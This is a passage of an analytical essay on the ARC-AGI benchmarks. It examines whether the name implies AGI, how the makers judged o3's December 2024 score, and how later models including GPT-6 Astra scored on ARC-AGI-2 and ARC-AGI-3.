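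A valid test should agree with other tests of the same thing (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of different things (discriminant validity). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this for 56 benchmarks by comparing how 53 models ranked on each. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. For capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, the rankings on two benchmarks with the same label were often no more alike than the rankings on two with different labels. The rankings on BBQ, a test of social bias, were closer to those on the reasoning tests than to those on the other bias tests. So a benchmark's name can be a bad guide to what it measures, even when its creators are sincere.

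ARC scores stayed low for years while scores on other benchmarks rose, so the puzzles must have been measuring something the other tests missed. This is rough evidence of discriminant validity, but it doesn't show that the puzzles measured general intelligence, because models might also have been bad at reading grids. Agreement between the first two versions of ARC would be weak evidence, since both use the same format. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with a similar design sometimes agreed more closely than benchmarks on the same subject.

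In 2019, Chollet left open whether scores predict anything outside the test. The question remains open, apart from the makers' one example of the coding tools. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, concludes that a score is evidence of understanding only if we also know something about how the system got it.

Construct validity makes it awkward for ARC-AGI's makers to deny that passing it means AGI. Bean and colleagues write that if a benchmark is highly valid as a measure of intelligence, then a model that does well is "in some sense 'intelligent'". By the same reasoning, a perfect score on ARC-AGI should be good evidence of AGI if the benchmark is a highly valid measure of it. If the score is not good evidence, the benchmark presumably measures something else and is misnamed. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) poses nearly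 the same choice when it asks whether o3's success shows intelligence or shows that ARC-AGI is of limited use for measuring it.

ARC-AGI's makers compare it to a yardstick, which can measure a plank up to a yard long but can only show that a longer one exceeds a yard. ARC-AGI could similarly be a valid measure of low levels of general intelligence that stops working near the top. The makers could then take low scores seriously without treating a perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

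A yardstick measures length, which is a single quantity, but AGI by the makers' definition has breadth as well as degree. A system could get a perfect score on grid puzzles and still be unable to learn a trade. The metaphor works much better for fluid intelligence, which might be a single ability that systems have more or less of, so "fluid intelligence yardstick" would be easier to defend.

### The case for the name

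A name can also indicate what a piece of work is about, just as a cancer charity's name doesn't imply that it has a cure. When the prize launched, The Decoder's *$1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research* treated AGI in this sense, as a direction in which Chollet wanted to steer research. That reading fits the makers' stated purpose well, and it requires only that a winning system be relevant to AGI.

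Naming a benchmark for AGI still claims that it is relevant to AGI. Mitchell describes what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that any improvement in AI lies on a continuous path to general intelligence. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Naming a benchmark after AGI encourages this assumption, even in people who know that AGI is distant.

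The makers' strongest precedent is breast cancer screening, which is named after a disease that most of the women called back turn out not to have. A good screening test misses few real cases, but the tradeoff is many false alarms. ARC-AGI has the same structure, with AGI as the disease and a pass as a positive result. The makers say that every AGI would pass and that some other systems would too, and nobody thinks a screening programme contradicts itself by saying the equivalent about cancer.

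Cancer screening also has safeguards that ARC-AGI lacks. After a positive screening result, a doctor can order a biopsy, which is much better at telling cancer from a false alarm. No such second test exists for AGI, and ARC-AGI's makers have responded to a pass by designing another screening test. Health services also know roughly how often their tests raise false alarms and can tell patients, while nobody knows this for ARC-AGI and the next generation of models. And because the test is called "screening", patients hear from the start that a positive result isn't a diagnosis, while ARC-AGI's name includes no such warning.

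A closer comparison is Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-level academic questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) says that high accuracy "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities" or AGI, because the exam covers closed questions with checkable answers and leaves out open-ended research. The paper also anticipates complaints about its dramatic title, conceding that the exam might be the last academic exam models need but is far from the last benchmark.

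Humanity's Last Exam carries essentially the same disclaimer, so ARC-AGI's is not a peculiar evasion. Both disclaimers appeared before any model had done well on the benchmark. But Humanity's Last Exam warns against an inference to AGI that its title doesn't invite, whereas ARC-AGI's makers have to contradict the most natural reading of a name they picked.

### How people read the scores

Journalists have mostly reported the disclaimer. *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, a press story from around the end of 2024, adds "but it's still not AGI" in its headline. In *Nature*, Jones described ARC-AGI as a test that "marks progress towards" AGI and reported Chollet's view that a high score doesn't mean AGI has been achieved. Both writers stated the position correctly, though the first evidently thought readers needed to be told that passing the test doesn't mean AGI.

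Other headlines used the name more literally. *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI* (McKay, 2025) sounds as if AGI already exists and needs to be graded. In September 2026 The Next Web ran a report on GPT-6 Astra under the headline "OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model", and gave search engines the title *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). Both titles attach "AGI" to a score on a set of games, even though the article is sceptical and its standfirst reports that the benchmark's makers are not claiming AGI.

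Readers posting without an editor have gone further. The day after OpenAI revealed o3, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, wrote that the model's "most fervent believers think AGI has already arrived". They may have had reasons other than ARC-AGI, since o3 also did well at mathematics and programming. But one online commenter reasoned directly from the benchmark's name, quoting the expanded version, which ends with "for Artificial General Intelligence", and concluding that a high enough score must be a threshold for claiming AGI. In a different discussion, someone defending the benchmark's makers admitted that the name might mislead but pointed out that Chollet had been very clear.

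A few headlines and comments show that the misreading happens, but not how common it is. They also show that careful journalists can prevent it when they have room for an extra clause.

### Consistent but easy to misread

ARC-AGI's makers don't contradict themselves when they decline to call a high-scoring model AGI. Passing a test can be necessary for AGI without being sufficient, and the makers claim neither by putting "AGI" in the name. Accusing them of inconsistency assumes they used the name to promise that any model that passes is AGI, and their statements since June 2024 show that they never made that promise.

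Whether the name communicates responsibly is a separate question, because it depends on what the audience is likely to conclude. The makers chose a very wide audience. ARC Prize (2024) wrote a day after the launch that its goal was to make the public more aware of progress, or the lack of it, towards AGI. It counted 675,000 social media views and 15,000 website visits, or 45 views per visit. Most of those views probably came from people who saw the name and a sentence or two but never reached a page or interview where the makers explained what a solution would mean.

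The name is a poor choice for that audience, but a forgivable one. It replaced a name that was causing confusion, it describes what the makers are interested in, and changing it again would disrupt years of published results. The slogans around it are harder to excuse. The Foundation's website calls ARC-AGI-1 "a true measure of AGI", which encourages readers to draw the conclusion that the makers reject when a model scores well. The makers could delete the phrase without losing anything.

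The benchmark's makers also benefited from the slogans while scores were low. Their position implies only that a model which fails the puzzles is not AGI, yet in 2024 they also announced that progress towards AGI had stalled. They shouldn't have encouraged people to read low scores as a measurement of AGI if they don't want high scores read that way.

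## How the position was applied to o3

Before o3, every system did badly on ARC-AGI, so its makers could say that passing wouldn't mean AGI without having to judge an actual model. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, had scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1. The same day, Chollet called the result a "genuine breakthrough" and said he didn't think o3 was AGI. Whether this was an existing position or a new one depends on what he and his colleagues had said earlier that year.

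### Predictions before the result

In the June 2024 interview, Chollet told Patel that he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% within a year. o3 did so six months later. Chollet also said he would think language models were on the path to AGI if he saw a critical mass of cases in which a model adapted on the spot to a task that was new relative to its training data. A high ARC score was evidence of this only if nobody had trained the model to anticipate the hidden puzzles, so his "Quite possibly, yes" about being on track for AGI was conditional from the start.

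The title of TwinMind's *If an LLM solves this then we'll probably have AGI*, an automated summary of a five-minute clip from the interview, omits the condition and credits the claim to Chollet. He didn't say that in the interview. Patel had asked about being on track for AGI, not about having it, and Chollet later added that even a solution without shortcuts needn't be AGI.

Chollet and Patel also discussed how hard it would be to make language models reason. Patel's more optimistic friends expected developers to add deliberate reasoning fairly easily within a couple of years. Chollet thought this was the hard part. He expected the winning system to be mostly a search through possible programs, guided by a neural network.

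OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, three months later, and it scored 18% on the semi-private tasks. o1's accuracy on a mathematics exam had risen steadily with each multiplication of its computing time, and people were asking whether more computing would be enough for AGI. ARC Prize answered "Not quite" in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), under the heading "Is AGI Here?". It argued that brute-force search improves in the same way, but would need over 100 million candidate programs per puzzle to beat ARC, whereas people think of a handful and check them. Knoop made the same argument in October, in the talk he shared with Chollet. Chollet said there that machines would need a "massive jump" before they could build their own models of new problems, and that AGI would still be "a very long way off after that".

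In his assessment of o3, Chollet wrote that ARC-AGI's makers had repeated "dozens of times this year" that it is not an acid test for AGI. That count is plausible, since the October talk collected material from a tour of more than a dozen universities, where many audiences had probably heard some version of the caveat. But in September and October the makers said only that a brute-force solution wouldn't be AGI, which leaves open whether they would count an efficient one. Of these statements, only Chollet's remark to Patel in June clearly covers a solution without shortcuts.

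The makers had also encouraged the opposite view, and a listener could fairly have concluded from their remarks that solving ARC and building AGI were much the same thing. When the host of The Cognitive Revolution asked Knoop what he expected from a world with AGI, Knoop imagined that someone had solved ARC and predicted that the solution's first uses would be "very boring", such as making office automation more reliable. In October he told his audience that one of them "might be able to crack AGI".

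Knoop also predicted in October that the solution would come from an outsider, not a commercial lab training massive models. He was wrong about the original puzzles, since a commercial lab built the first system to score above 85% on them.

ARC-AGI's makers had begun to play down the test before o3's result was public. In early December, ARC Prize (2024) disclosed that the 2020 contestants, all using some form of brute-force search, had together solved 49% of the private tasks. It concluded that a large fraction of the benchmark carried little useful signal about general intelligence, and said it would launch a second version in 2025. Yet in their technical report on the contest, Chollet and colleagues called it the most important unsolved benchmark in AI.

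### The December 2024 test

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the Foundation's staff ran o3 on the 100 semi-private tasks and the 400 public evaluation tasks. At OpenAI's direction, they used two levels of computing power, with 6 samples (separate attempts) per task at the lower level and 1,024 at the higher.

| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Tokens used | Listed cost per task |
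|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| Semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
| Public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $167 |
| Public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

On the semi-private tasks, o3 averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample at both levels. The higher level, which used about 172 times as much computing, therefore gave o3 many more attempts but not longer ones, and raised its score by about 12 percentage points. ARC Prize's post doesn't explain how OpenAI turned 1,024 attempts into a final answer.

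The costs are estimates, because o3 had no price when ARC Prize tested it. The first published figure for the cheaper semi-private run was about $20 per task. ARC Prize recalculated the costs in March 2025 using the price of OpenAI's o1-pro, and again in December 2025 using the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. The $167 in the third row seems to be left over from the March revision, since it implies about $600 per million tokens. At $80 per million, it would be about $22. The choice of price also determines whether o3's 75.7% on the cheaper semi-private run was within the cost limit for ARC Prize's public leaderboard. The run would have cost about $20,000 at the March price, twice the limit, but $2,680 at the current one.

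In *How should we test AI for human-level intelligence?*, Jones (2025) compared o3's 87.5% with a previous best of 55.5%. But the 55.5% came from a different hidden set and from a contest with strict limits on computing power. Jeremy Berman's 53.6% is a better comparison because it was the best earlier score on the semi-private tasks and on the same leaderboard. o3's 75.7% is still a very large improvement on that score.

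o3's higher score was above the 85% target set by the benchmark's makers. It didn't win the prize, which also required an open-source program that could run on the contest's hardware. Chollet still treated the score as a pass when he explained why passing wasn't enough to show general intelligence.

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training set, or 300 tasks. The rules allowed this, since the set exists for training. It also fits what Chollet said in June, when he accepted that a model might need some ARC-like material to pick up core knowledge but thought it wouldn't need tens of millions of puzzles. However, OpenAI shared no further details, so ARC Prize couldn't tell whether the company had also trained o3 on generated puzzles, the shortcut Chollet had worried about. He nevertheless described o3 as able to adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He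 may well have been right, but he had told Patel that he would need to know how a model got its score, and in December he had only part of that information about o3.

### The reasons Chollet gave

"Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI", Chollet wrote, and added that he didn't think o3 was AGI yet. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, so it needs its own evidence. Chollet gave two reasons for it.

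One was that o3 still failed some very easy tasks, which he took to indicate "fundamental differences with human intelligence". At the higher compute setting, it had failed 34 of the 400 public tasks, or about 9%. ARC Prize called these straightforward for humans and published three of them. The programmer Simon Willison, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, was reassured to find he could solve one, which involves drawing a line between single blue squares and turning any rectangle the line crosses blue.

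But people fail these tasks too. In the New York University study, online workers given two attempts solved 60.2% of the same public set, so o3 failed far fewer tasks than a typical participant. Its failures may show that it is unlike a person, as Chollet said, but such a system could still be generally intelligent. The failures would be stronger evidence against its general intelligence if they were concentrated in some kind of puzzle that ordinary people find easy. ARC Prize evidently didn't know whether they were, since it released the data and asked the public to look for a pattern.

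His other reason was that early testing suggested ARC-AGI-2, then unreleased, might reduce o3's score to under 30% even at high compute, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. This is the better argument, because if solving ARC-AGI is necessary for general intelligence, a large gap on puzzles that ordinary people can solve is evidence that a system lacks it. However, readers had to rely on a test they couldn't yet see. Chollet also drew from this argument a general criterion for when AGI will have arrived, which ARC-AGI's makers have used ever since.

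Chollet didn't use o3's cost as an argument against calling it AGI. The post says that ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per task, much less than o3 cost, and that o3's price would probably fall quickly. But in September, ARC Prize had called efficiency "critical to the definition of AGI" while discussing how much computing a model uses. Chollet's 2019 formula defines efficiency as needing little prior knowledge and little experience, and doesn't include computing. o3 saw the same few demonstrations as a person, so its high cost doesn't by itself show that it learned inefficiently in his sense. Its training on 300 similar puzzles is more relevant, because it gave the model experience that most people don't have.

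Chollet also described two limitations of o3, though he said he was speculating about how it worked. He thought it searched through chains of reasoning in ordinary language, guided by a second model that judged them. Unlike computer code, such reasoning can't be run on the demonstrations to check whether it produces the right grids, so the second model might misjudge it on unfamiliar problems. He also believed o3 had learned from examples of reasoning labelled by human experts, whereas a program like AlphaZero can teach itself a board game by playing.

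### The retest in April 2025

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports its scores on the semi-private sets of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. At low reasoning effort, o3 scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2. At medium effort, it scored 53% and 2.9%.

At high effort, o3 often timed out or returned nothing, so the test produced no usable score. It answered 37 of the 100 older tasks, 82% of them correctly, and 15 of the 120 newer ones, 6% of them correctly. ARC Prize regarded these percentages as an upper bound at best and warned against reporting them as scores, because the tasks o3 answered first tended to be the easy ones.

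These ARC-AGI-2 scores are all far below 30%, but they don't strictly confirm Chollet's forecast, which was about the December model. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model. It could take images as input, had been tuned for chat and other products, and had less computing power available when it answered. OpenAI said it hadn't trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize now calls the December model o3-preview to distinguish the two.

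Chollet's forecast was still very probably right, and if anything he overestimated o3. On ARC-AGI-1, o3-preview's cheaper run scored about one and a half times as much as the released model at medium effort. To reach 30% on ARC-AGI-2, it would have needed ten times the released model's score.

His forecast for people has less support. Members of the public averaged about 60% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. A smart person might do much better, but scoring 95% means solving 114 of the 120 tasks, and the Foundation didn't give the whole set to anyone in its study.

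The retest also changed the argument about the publicly released o3. That model hadn't passed ARC-AGI-1, so nobody needed to argue that passing was insufficient. But its 53% was close to what ordinary people score, so the case against its general intelligence rested on its 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2.

### Who agreed

The economist Tyler Cowen declared that o3 was AGI, and wrote a day later that he didn't mind if others preferred not to call it that, according to Yarrow Bouchard's *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. Bouchard considered the 3% score a "conclusive disconfirmation" of Cowen's claim. The score disconfirms it only if solving such puzzles is necessary for AGI, which a commenter, David Mathers, doubted. Mathers has a doctorate from Oxford, but couldn't solve one of the puzzles in a few minutes. He reasoned that since he was a general intelligence, solving all of them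 couldn't be required. Bouchard had also missed one of that puzzle's rules. Their experience is a good argument against requiring a perfect score, but a weak one for counting a system that fails 97% of the tasks as AGI.

*Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory* (2022) makes a weaker claim for o3 in a passage added after the announcement. It calls o3 "at least, a form of AGI" because of its results in mathematics, programming and ARC, but grants that the model makes strange mistakes and can't do everything an average person can. If that means there are things o3 can't learn to do, o3 is not AGI by the makers' definition. The disagreement is mostly about whether "AGI" should require the full range of human abilities.

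*ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, a forum post from December 2024, takes nearly the opposite view to Chollet's. It argues that the benchmark is a test of AGI, despite what its developer says, and that o3's training made its score misleading. But it also describes the contest entries trained on ARC puzzles as "very clearly not generally intelligent". An ensemble of such entries had already come close to the target, which undermines the post's claim that the benchmark tests for AGI.

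Most published responses agreed that o3 wasn't AGI, usually because of abilities that the puzzles don't test. Marcus, in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, said that the test was at most necessary and didn't address factuality or common sense. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, quoted in *OpenAI's o3 model aced a test of AI reasoning*, called the result "a very impressive leap in performance". He suggested recognising AGI by whether a system has all the components of human cognition, and thought that commercial systems lacked several, including memory for past events and the ability to monitor their own thinking. That would test how a system is built, whereas Chollet's definition covers only how well it learns.

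Marcus objected more to how OpenAI presented the result. Viewers could easily have thought that o3 had taken the test without training for it, as a person would, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, added to the confusion by saying that the company hadn't targeted the test. Marcus wanted a score for the same model without the ARC training, and reported that Chollet publicly agreed. ARC Prize acknowledged in its post that it hadn't run that comparison. The April scores don't provide it either, because so much else about the model had changed.

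Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud of Lab42, a Swiss institute that hosted the 2022 and 2023 ARC contests, went further than Chollet and denied that the score showed any intelligence. In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that ARC puzzles are unusually convenient problems because every rule combines operations from a small, fixed set, and a solver can check a candidate rule against the demonstrations before submitting an answer. With enough computing, a solver can therefore keep trying combinations until one fits. Outside the test, people often get only one try, as when pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink. People also have to work out what kind of problem they are facing, which is known in advance for every ARC puzzle.

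This is a strong argument that a pass is insufficient for AGI, but it explains o3's score less well. Pfister and Jud say that o3 succeeded by trying out predefined operations on a massive scale, and they cite Chollet's description of its search. But Chollet was guessing about the mechanism, and on his account o3 couldn't run its candidate solutions on the demonstrations, a check that mass trial depends on. The scores are also hard to explain by brute force. An earlier system by Ryan Greenblatt, which had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs for each puzzle and tested them all, scored 43%, while o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle. Each of those attempts was long enough to contain plenty of trial and error, so Pfister and Jud could still be partly right.

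The proposed replacement for ARC was a benchmark of unfamiliar simulated worlds. In one, a system would control a robot on Mars and build housing for astronauts. In another, it would produce a chemical element on a gas planet in a universe with four spatial dimensions. The benchmark had only been outlined, so nobody knew how o3 would have done on it.

### Whether the verdict was new

When Chollet said in December that passing ARC-AGI isn't the same as achieving AGI, he was repeating a distinction he had already made, not inventing one to avoid conceding that OpenAI had built an AGI. He called o3's result a "breakthrough", which matches the "huge milestone" he had predicted in June.

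Chollet's denial that o3 was AGI went beyond his earlier position, which implies only that a system that passes may or may not be AGI. He therefore needed further evidence and, consistent with that position, looked for it in easy tasks that the system failed. But he also widened what counts as a failure. Before o3, failing had meant a low score on the whole benchmark. In December he treated a few dozen unsolved puzzles and a forecast for an unreleased test as enough, though only the forecast has held up well.

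Chollet revised his view of language models more than his view of the test. In June he had called them "an off-ramp on the path to AGI". In December he wrote that o3 had fixed their fundamental limitation, the inability to recombine knowledge when facing a new task. He reconciled these statements by describing o3 as a program search guided by a language model, close to the hybrid he had predicted would solve ARC, though he noted important differences. His prediction was fairly accurate if that description is right, but Patel's friends were more accurate if o3 was essentially a language model trained to think for longer. In April 2025, ARC Prize still called its own explanation of o3's performance speculative.

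A year after the o3 announcement, ARC Prize stood by both parts of its verdict, ranking reasoning systems alongside the invention of language models and writing that AGI still needed new ideas. Chollet's own emphasis had changed within three weeks of announcing a breakthrough, when he wrote on Bluesky that solving ARC-AGI-1 gives little information about how intelligent a system is.

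## How the position was applied to ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's best argument against calling o3 an AGI was that it would do badly on ARC-AGI-2. It did, but by July 2026 the leading models were solving nine in ten of those puzzles, and in September an OpenAI model got an almost perfect score on the games of ARC-AGI-3. The benchmarks' makers then had to decide what to conclude about a model that had passed all their tests.

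### ARC-AGI-2 from 3% to 96%

When the Foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, the best models scored in the low single digits, and o3 scored 2.9% a month later. By December, according to ARC Prize, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at a cost of $2.20 per task. A system from a company called Poetiq, which used Google's Gemini 3 Pro and refined its answers over several rounds, scored 54% at $30 per task. Both scores were below the 60% that members of the public averaged on the same set of puzzles.

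Scores rose even faster in the next six months. ARC Prize's *Results*, the Foundation's table of scores, lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% on 9 June 2026, above the contest's 85% target. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% a month later, and GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% in November. Small models improved too. In August, Qwen3.8-27B, which can run on the contest's modest hardware, reached 42.4%, more than the best commercial model had scored eight months earlier.

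By then ARC-AGI-1 could measure little further progress. Ten of the models listed since June scored exactly 98.5% on it, and none scored higher. The remaining 1.5% probably consists of puzzles that are ambiguous or contain a mistake.

### How the makers explained the rise

*ARC-AGI-3*, published by the benchmark's makers in April 2026, gives two explanations for the higher ARC-AGI-2 scores that don't fit together well. It says that current models "excel at reasoning" and that progress on ARC-AGI-2 had "precisely" confirmed this. But the makers also believed that practice on huge numbers of similar puzzles had raised the scores. If so, nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of the rise came from practice, and "precisely" is too strong a word. There is independent evidence that reasoning did get better, since AI coding tools improved over the same period.

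*ARC-AGI-3* also gives the makers' main argument that these models still fell short of AGI. It says a reasoning model can automate work in a field only if the underlying language model already knows enough about the field and there is an exact way to check whether an answer is right. Programming meets both conditions, since the internet is full of code and a program either passes its tests or fails them. The makers inferred that a model's reasoning is tied to its knowledge, unlike human reasoning, which they said is not bound by knowledge of the subject.

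That contrast is too sharp, because people also reason better about subjects they know. Few of us could follow an argument in tax law without some preparation. The defensible claim is that people need much less preparation than models do, which is a difference of degree that a test could measure.

ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to be that test. Its games necessarily meet the second condition, because a player finds out immediately when a level is won, so the designers tried to make sure that models had no relevant knowledge. They published only 25 games, kept 110 hidden, and deliberately made the hidden ones unlike the public ones. They considered two games probably too similar if one program could play both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. They also had a program press buttons at random and rejected levels that it won more than once in 10,000 tries, though they tolerated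 some lucky wins on the easy opening levels.

These measures address the weaknesses that brute-force search and practice on generated puzzles had exposed in the grid puzzles. A pass on ARC-AGI-3 should therefore be better evidence of general intelligence than a pass on ARC-AGI-2.

### How ARC-AGI-3 is scored

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE, and the makers pronounce it "Ray". An action is one move in the game. Thinking, using tools and retrying inside the model don't count. For each level that a system completes, its score is

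*(human baseline ÷ system's actions)²*

where the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed that level. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it scores (10 ÷ 20)², or 25%. Without the square it would get 50%, which the makers thought too generous for such inefficient play. A system that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% for a level. (The formula as printed in the paper applies the limit before squaring, which would allow about 132%, but the text gives 115%.)

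Later levels count for more, because they require the player to combine everything learned so far. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on up to 5, for a total of 15. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and a system matches it on the first three, takes 20 actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth:

| Level | Weight | System's actions | Level score | Added to the game score |
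|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 100% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 10 | 100% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 3/15 | 10 | 100% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 4/15 | 20 | 25% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 5/15 | not completed | 0% | 0% |
| Game | | | | 46.7% |

If the slow level had been the first instead of the fourth, the score would have been 61.7%.

The levels a system completes also limit its score for the game. Four levels out of five carry 10/15 of the weight, so a system that completes only those can't score more than 66.7%, however fast it was. The final score is the average over all the games.

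A middling score is hard to interpret because it could come from a system that learns every game slowly or from one that learns some games well and others not at all. A system that finished every level of every game but took about 1.8 times as many actions as the baseline would score around 30%, and so would a system that played three games in ten at the human level and made no progress in the rest.

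### What the Foundation said at the launch

ARC-AGI-3 came out on 25 March 2026. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported, "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The ARC-AGI-3 paper gives separate scores for four leading models, ranging from 0.10% for Grok 4.20 to 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6.

ARC Prize used these scores to argue that AGI had not arrived. When it released its data on human players in April, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." This applied its claim that a system that fails ARC-AGI cannot be AGI.

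According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Chollet saw only two positions at the launch. Either AGI is possible, in which case it will eventually solve ARC-AGI-3 because ordinary people can, or AI is just an automation tool that will need human help with every new task. But someone could also believe that AI will soon handle most new tasks unaided and still have trouble with a few kinds, perhaps including ARC-AGI-3's games. Such a system would not be AGI by Chollet's definition, but it would clearly be more than an automation tool.

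Their claim that passing doesn't show AGI is harder to find in the launch material. In September the Foundation wrote that it had made clear at the launch that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The launch announcement contains no caveat about AGI. The April version of the paper doesn't contain the quoted words either, and its closest remark is that the benchmark is meant to capture "aspects of general intelligence". The Foundation may have given the caveat at its launch event, where Chollet and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed how to measure intelligence.

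Even so, the makers didn't invent the caveat after the fact. Kamradt had made the same point about ARC-AGI-3 in December 2025. Lukas Donkers, a game developer who worked on the benchmark, also said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that saturating it wouldn't mean we have AGI. That article appeared in the spring of 2026, when no leading model had reached 1%. But the makers left the caveat out of the announcement that most people would read.

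### From under 1% to 30%

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 barely changed at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a review by the Foundation's staff of 160 recorded games and the reasoning behind them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, which was lower than its predecessor's score at the benchmark's launch.

Around the beginning of June, Claude Opus 4.8 took the lead on ARC-AGI-3 with about 1.5%. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (SOTA means state of the art) describes how the model cleared three levels of a game called DC22, then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, switching between five conflicting theories of how the game worked and repeating the same clicks. Four of the 11 people the Foundation tested on the same game finished it. This looks like a real failure to learn, because the model could think of explanations but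 couldn't use what happened on the screen to rule out the wrong ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, it was the first leading model to complete one of the games in a verified test. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), finished five public games that no model had beaten before. The Foundation had little time to test Claude Opus 5 and ran the games only at the model's high reasoning setting, not the maximum.

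Anthropic didn't explain why Opus 5 had improved so much. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* considered targeted training a plausible cause, noting that independent tests suggested narrower gains elsewhere. The ARC Prize Foundation had anticipated such training and wanted its official leaderboard to discount gains from training on games similar to the benchmark's. But hiding the benchmark's games doesn't prevent companies from training on similar ones, and the Foundation can't inspect their training data.

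### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In early September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize published the model's results on the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize had tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort, using both of ARC Prize's harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects, while the Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own memory features.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
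|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

With the Provider Adapter, Astra did almost equally well at every reasoning setting, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% probably means nothing. Its results varied much more with the Standard harness, where it did twice as well with reasoning off as with reasoning set low. One possible explanation is that a model with private reasoning turned off has to do its working in the visible reply, which can be kept for later turns, while the harness discards private reasoning. A little private reasoning might then be worse than none. If so, the Standard scores depend heavily on what reasoning is lost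 between turns.

The Next Web pointed out that many people compared Astra's 99.9%, from the Provider Adapter, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the Standard harness. The outlet had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI had measured 38.3% for Sol with memory features, though on the public games. The harness added about 37 points to Astra's score, but Sol scored far below 99.9% with similar help, so the headline claim that Astra's score came from the harness and not the model is only partly right.

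The Foundation also looked at how Astra played and found that it invented a shorthand for each game in its notes. In one game, with movable parts of different colours, it wrote `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` to plan a sequence of changes to the parts with colours 8 and 10. In another experiment, the Foundation let Astra write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra began with a pathfinding program, then added rules for combat and moving patrols, and a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Opus 4.8 had apparently lacked this ability to check its predictions three months earlier, when it couldn't choose between its five theories. The Foundation treats the coding experiment separately because its human testers had no such tools, not even a notepad.

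### The failed expectation about action efficiency

In the maximum-effort run with the Provider Adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and it used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The baseline is a median, so a person who completes a level has about an even chance of matching or beating it.

The makers hadn't expected this. Before the launch, they thought action efficiency would keep separating people from AI, because even an AI that could finish a game would probably have to try many more actions than a person would. That was reasonable at the time, given the results from a few preview games the Foundation had released in the summer of 2025. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* reports that over 1,200 people played these games more than 3,900 times. The Foundation also ran a contest for AI systems on the preview games. The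 two best entries scored 12.58% and 6.71%, and both worked by trying as many actions as they could in the hope of finding a winning combination.

Leading models turned out to behave differently. The Foundation now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which the hard part for a model is understanding how a game works, and a model that does understand it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Counting these models' actions therefore adds little to counting the levels they complete.

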